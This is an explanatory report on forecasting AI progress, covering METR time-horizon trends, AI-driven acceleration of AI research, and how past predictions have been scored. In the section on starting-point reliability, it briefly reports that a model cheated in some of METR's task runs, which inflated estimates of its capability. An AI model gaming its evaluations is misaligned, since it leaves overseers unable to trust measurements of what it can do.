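| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (late 2027) |
| 4 months | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 196 days | 22 months (January 2028) | 45 months (December 2029) |

The fastest and slowest rates both come from METR (2026), which found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for all models since 2019. A forecaster has to decide which period is the better guide. The recent period reflects how companies train models now, but it includes fewer models. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it studied, apparently because "reasoning" models improve faster than the older kind. Several curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise rate.

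In November METR added some much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, starting from 40 hours in September, the horizon would reach a working month around April 2027, close to the middle row of the table. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the old and new horizons come from different sets of tasks.

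A single date also leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast she made in January, when the record was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40. By March she thought the whole forecast was too low.

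### How reliable is the starting point?

METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models failed so few of the tasks it had at the time. As Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, so even if the doubling time were known to be four months, a date projected from it would be uncertain by more than a year.

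Cheating caused an even larger spread in estimates. In June, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. At four months per doubling, month-long tasks would be 15 months away on the lowest figure and 5 months away on the middle one, and would already be possible on the highest.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample of human testers "exceedingly small" and biased. An error that affects all tasks equally has a limited effect on the date. If METR's testers took twice as long as good professionals would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same and the date would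 move by one doubling time. An error that grows with task length is worse because it changes the doubling time. Something like this may have happened in January, when METR added and removed tasks. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, even though the models hadn't changed.

Requiring higher reliability pushes the date back. Mythos had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, 5.8 doublings short of a working month. At four months per doubling, reaching a working month would take 23 months, instead of 13.5 at 50% reliability. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so the delay should stay roughly constant.

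### Do the results carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with a definite right answer. They resemble work a new hire could do without knowing the company. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The November tests included some work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

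In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI performs far worse in real work than on tests. Using the companies' internal data, he estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Extrapolating from METR's graph gives horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

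A fixed gap of a factor of 33 would only delay the predicted date by about 20 months, since it equals about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's own summary of the data sounds more impressive. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's agents had done on tasks half as long, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

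Both accounts can be right. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two figures for each month puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 or 17 in October. This crude calculation from four numbers suggests that agents got much better at long tasks they usually fail and only slightly more dependable on short ones. Researchers may also assign harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models.

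### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI improves AI, as I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires, the doubling time should shrink. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach month-long tasks in 12 months and year-long tasks in 21. With a constant four-month doubling time, it would take 13.5 and 28 months. If each doubling took 10% *more* time than the one before, it would take 15 and 38 months. Acceleration therefore affects forecasts of distant milestones much more than forecasts of the next one. Recent doubling times already include whatever AI has contributed so far, so a forecaster also has to avoid counting that contribution twice.

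The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation inside the company that drew on staff interviews, training data and results from unreleased models. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated an overall speedup of about 2 times and thought anything from 1.3 to 3 was possible.

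METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without its help would be about 1.2 times as fast. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

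Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that researchers on both sides are very unsure how to interpret it. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining what drives the speedup could help others go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR takes no payment for its work, though according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

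METR itself gives other reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but companies also spend money on staff, data and smaller experiments, so the two findings could both be true.

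Other estimates of AI's contribution are very different. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that AI had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

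A test with public models found much smaller gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had already worked on for nearly two years. People needed about $2,500 worth of effort for each 1% improvement. The best two models achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and AI was cheaper than people only for budgets of at most $3,300. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements, but frontier research has the same problem.

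Forecasters who expect fast progress put most weight on the Anthropic result. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The AI Futures Project built its *AI 2027* scenario on the same feedback loop. According to Naam, the scenario had AI doing software tasks that take people months by now, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027. Twice the usual progress is a large change, but a runaway process depends on the multiple continuing to rise. Having gone from 1 to 2, it could reach 10, or it could stay at 2 if human judgment or slow experiments hold back the rest of the work.

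### Chips, electricity and customers

An AI that could do all the thinking in AI research would still need computers to run experiments. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and wasn't confident. Beyond a year, spending has to level off at some point. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most each used at least $23,000 worth a day in October at list prices, about twice September's figure. If that doubled every month for another year, it would reach $94 million a day per researcher. Data centers and power plants can't grow that fast, so progress will slow down if it depends on such increases, though cheaper models would delay the slowdown.

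Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize slow adoption, which would delay AI's effects on the economy more than it would delay progress inside the AI companies. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* likewise argues that a new record on METR's graph won't by itself persuade businesses to hand control to AI.

### Why do the forecasts differ so much?

An AI could do a month of programming and still not be superintelligent, because it could be worse than the best humans at running a company or choosing a research question. When METR published the first version of its graph in 2025, many readers took it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the study provided little evidence about AGI and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive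 forecasts.

Published dates refer to very different achievements:

| Who | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | Within 1 to 10 years |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a conversation test, a language puzzle test and a school math exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
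| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI: AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 |

Metaculus is a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public. The dates from Metaculus and the institute are medians. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 doesn't belong in the table because it is a target, not a forecast.

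The institute's AGI dates seem more definite than they are. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The 2050 date assumes that it will, and marks the year by which AGI would then have a 50% chance of having arrived. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and would not put the chance at 50% until some later year.

Definitions account for most of the spread in these medians. The median for the institute's experts moved by 20 years when the question changed from long software tasks to AGI, and the median for its superforecasters moved by 19. The two groups were only two or three years apart on either question. Metaculus forecasters added four years when the tests got harder. But medians don't show how much people disagree within each group, so differences in belief are larger than they appear in the table.

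The 20-year gap reflects a belief about what happens after AI masters software. The AI Futures Project expects such systems to speed up research so much that broader abilities follow quickly. The institute's panelists apparently expect AI to need decades to master the remaining professions. Both groups could still hold their views about AGI if AI passes the eight-hour software test in 2028. The panelists would find it much harder to explain an AI that had started to design useful experiments or had learned an unfamiliar profession without special training.

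Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September. He could accept every measurement on METR's graph and still expect the trend to stop short of that level. His objection doesn't imply a date, because somebody might find another route next year or not for 50 years. But a forecaster who thinks he might be right shouldn't rely on the doubling formula alone. If there is a 30% chance that LeCun is right, and a 60% chance that language models reach human level by 2035 if he is wrong, their overall chance of getting there by then is 42%. Any chance of success by another route would add to that.

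## Whose predictions have held up?

Since 2020, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, and enthusiasts have usually come closest. Some forecasts overestimated AI's effects on the world, and others underestimated them. Every predicted date for human-level AI that has already passed was too early, but most of the dates people now give are still in the future.

### Have experts always said that thinking machines were near?

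Some predictions about AI have held up. In July 1958 the New York Times reported on the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed with US Navy funding. In a demonstration, it learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. According to the newspaper, the Navy expected it eventually to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

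Around the same time, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both forecasts came true about 30 years late. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s, and a year later Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. By 1960, according to Communications of the ACM, Simon expected general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Three years later Life magazine quoted him as expecting human-level AI in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

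The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in a 1965 paper that compared AI research to alchemy. He argued that human experts rely on intuition and a feel for context, which nobody can write down as rules. He was right that programs built on explicit rules would stall, but he had also scorned chess programs, and one beat him in 1967. His argument applies less to today's neural networks, which learn from examples.

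Disappointment with AI led funders to cut their spending. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and the government then withdrew most of its support for the field. The American military cut its own spending in the mid-1970s. A second boom, in programs that imitated specialists' reasoning, collapsed in the late 1980s. IBM later lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. The pattern reversed during the 2010s, according to the same column, when neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another.

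In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates often differed by 50 years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 non-experts chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions.

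That conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had apparently used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. Someone who appealed to expert intuition counted as an expert, while an AI researcher who gave an argument might not. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong agreed about the error and sorted the predictions again:

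| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The samples are small, but the old joke that AI is always 20 years away seems to fit AGI researchers and futurists much better than the rest of the field. The dataset also counts each published prediction once, however many people contributed to it. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists. Most of them apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right, though they are rarely quoted.

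AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives two reasons why the predictions we remember tend to be too early: optimists are more likely to go into AI, and people are more likely to publish an exciting date than a dull one. AI Impacts guesses that the first effect makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier, and the second makes it less than a decade earlier.

### What do the false alarms prove?

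Past failed predictions are good reason to give very little weight to a confident announcement from an AI researcher, but they don't show that AI is still far off, though many people conclude that it is.

If enthusiasts say "within 20 years" equally often whether or not AI is near, their prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way and we have to rely on other evidence. It would be evidence against AI being near only if enthusiasts said it less often when AI was near, and nobody has suggested a reason why they would.

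The failure of every past prediction of AGI's arrival is also unsurprising. Any deadline that falls before AGI first arrives has to fail, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130.

History justifies adding time to an enthusiast's date. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and it took about 40. If a company leader who expects AGI in five years is wrong by the same factor, it will take 20 years and arrive in 2046 instead of 2031. One famous miss is a poor basis for a general correction, but even a correction this large would only delay the predicted date.

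The evidence has also improved. Armstrong and Sotala complained in 2012 that empirical evidence about AI timelines was "generally non-existent", and that forecasters almost never learned whether they had been right. Experts tend to forecast badly without such feedback. Forecasters can now extrapolate from measured results and, at least for AI test scores, check their predictions within a year. In *The Errors, Insights, and Lessons of Famous Artificial Intelligence Predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five well-known predictions, including Dreyfus's, and found that models did better than expert judgment. That favors the newer approach, although we could predict test scores perfectly and still learn little about superintelligence.

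### How is a forecast scored?

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the penalty (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did so in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their scores were

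(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84.

If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored about 0.001 and the other group about 0.007. The superforecasters' extra confidence could therefore improve their score by less than 0.01 but worsen it by more than 0.1.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 0% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.30.

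A prediction without a probability doesn't show how confident the forecaster was, and one without a clear threshold leaves people arguing over whether it came true. Yes-or-no predictions avoid the second problem. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing these grades is unusually open, but a 48% hit rate could be excellent for surprising predictions or bad for obvious ones, and readers can't tell which without probabilities.

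### Experts and superforecasters

The olympiad question came from a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The outcomes of three other AI questions are also now known. They covered competition mathematics (MATH), a multiple-choice exam in many subjects (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY).

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
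|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The four misses aren't independent, because a single large mistake about the general speed of AI progress would produce all of them.

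These forecasters were too optimistic about carbon removal, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions whose answers are now known, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

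People who worry about AI have also underestimated how fast it would progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the computing power that training transformative AI might take to estimate when it would arrive. A later review of her work, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she had predicted spending and chip prices well but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements.

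By the end of 2024, forecasters had adjusted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's survey predictions for 2025. Most of them had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
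| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (short computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualized | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though some of their precision was luck. The forecasters correctly predicted the FrontierMath result, but the test still contained the errors that Epoch AI fixed in 2026. Their one overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may also have been due to flaws in the test, since OpenAI's audit found many broken problems.

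They did worse on questions about revenue, public opinion and risk. Although they were enthusiastic about AI, they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. They overestimated how much the public would worry. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on such questions.

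The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel probably underestimated the pace of progress again. Its median expert forecast an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos had nearly reached that before the survey closed. GPT-6 Astra has a reported 50% time horizon of about a work week. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as Mythos's, its 80% horizon is nearly eight hours, the level the median expert forecast for 2030. This is a rough calculation across two sets of tasks, but the true figure would have to be less than half as large for the 3.4-hour forecast to hold.

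### Company leaders

Elon Musk has the clearest misses. In 2024, he expected AGI within a year or two, according to Communications of the ACM. Nearly two years later, he says the singularity has come, but that would make his prediction correct only under his own definition.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. If he meant all the world's code, he was wrong. He later said that the figure was accurate for many teams at Anthropic, which is a much easier target to meet. In an October 2024 essay he had written that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. He described it in useful detail as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. AI has since proved some unsolved theorems, but the essay's forecast can't be scored because "as early as" can't turn out to be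 wrong.

Sam Altman deserves credit for predicting in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights. OpenAI's unit distance result alone is enough to count his prediction as correct.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible. An outside grader, in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), judges three of his major predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fall away.

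### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well short of the predicted 85%.

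At 65% of the scenario's pace, everything takes about 1.5 times as long. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so the same events would run from about the end of 2027 to mid-2029.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) graded the predictions again, put the pace at 70% to 90%, and used 75% as a working figure. The change may come partly from the choice of questions. The graders dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including one for SWE-bench that had missed badly, and older predictions about computing power that had mostly been on pace. They say their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen. They also concede that China has not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

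Both averages are open to question because the writers graded themselves and had to decide what to grade against. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in their corrected forecast but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they first published, which contained an error. A reader who relied on that graph should use the lower figure.

Outside critics have concentrated on how much AI speeds up AI research, because the whole second half of the scenario depends on it. In the first grading, progress on that measure was only about 17% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project replies that it had mainly overestimated the speedup at the start, in early 2025. The scenario predicted a speedup of 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's October estimates for Anthropic imply that AI progress there was about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9 divided by 1.2). The two measures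 are not quite the same, and METR was very unsure of its figures, but if they are roughly right, much of the shortfall has disappeared.

Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 also can't confirm predictions for later years. People who expect steady improvement in AI and people who expect explosive progress in 2027 could have made the same forecasts for those two years.

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, wrote that parts of it reminded him of a thriller. Vivid detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%. At least one of the scenario's writers never considered it the most likely outcome. Replying to a skeptic's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), he said it was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a 20% chance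 of progress that fast or faster. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore consistent with his forecast.

The project's newer forecasts will be harder to score. Since the second grading, the project has said that they apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI has already paused training more than once this year, so if the dates pass without the predicted events, people could argue that this condition was never met.

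### Skeptics

Gary Marcus has been better at predicting what current models will get wrong than what later models will be unable to do. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4, then unreleased, would still make things up and reason unreliably, and it did. But GPT-4 also answered questions he had used to show the limits of earlier models, and generative AI did not "flame out".

In December 2024 Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. One of the tasks is turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Claude agents did that for Fermat's Last Theorem in September, but the bet requires AI to do it for arbitrary proofs.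 The list also includes writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, so Marcus may well win.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a skeptic, makes claims that people will be able to check at the end of next year. It predicts that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, or substantially speed up software projects. It also predicts that AI still won't be able to produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". The AI 2027 writer who replied on LessWrong, an enthusiast, agreed about the breakthroughs. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 has made that shared prediction look doubtful a year before the deadline.

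### Did anyone see the Riemann Hypothesis coming?

Hardly anyone predicted that Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann Hypothesis would come so soon. In a November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*, the median forecast for a proof was December 2059. According to Zvi, a Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and stood at 2035 just before the announcement. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said "maybe 2050" 35 days before it. Claude gave a proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

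Forecasters on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, were more hopeful. In June, the aggregator Coinrithm listed Manifold's forecast as a 41.9% chance that an AI program would resolve the hypothesis before 2035. Assuming a constant rate over those eight and a half years, that forecast implied a less than 3% chance of a proof by 20 November.

Only 21 forecasters were behind the 2059 date and 85 behind Manifold's figure, and many of them don't update their predictions often. A broader Metaculus question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, did better, with a combined forecast of 58% from 182 people in January 2025. Forecasters could apparently see that some great problem might be solved soon, but not which one. Armstrong and Sotala had explained why in 2012, using the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution depends on insight. People can't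 estimate when someone will have a new idea the way they can estimate how long a known amount of work will take.

Zvi reports that in December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician, that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. The bet was at even odds, so we can infer only that Schwartz put the chance above 50% and Litt put it below. Litt could have been right to put the chance at 5% and still lost.

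After the proof, prices on real-money markets implied a more than 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, before 2028, up from 5%. Zvi thinks 5% was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

### Are good short-term forecasters better guides to AGI?

So far there is no sign that people who expect a catastrophe or early human-level AI make better predictions than people who don't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on the questions that had come due was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Superforecasters in the same tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%. They predicted AI benchmark results poorly, which is a reason to trust that estimate less, but it doesn't show that the more worried participants were right. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected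 human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected them later.

One explanation is that people with very different timelines often expect similar benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean, so a year of scores that both sides predicted can't settle the argument. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades.

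The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, their scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor. Otherwise, both groups will score below 0.01, which will barely distinguish them.
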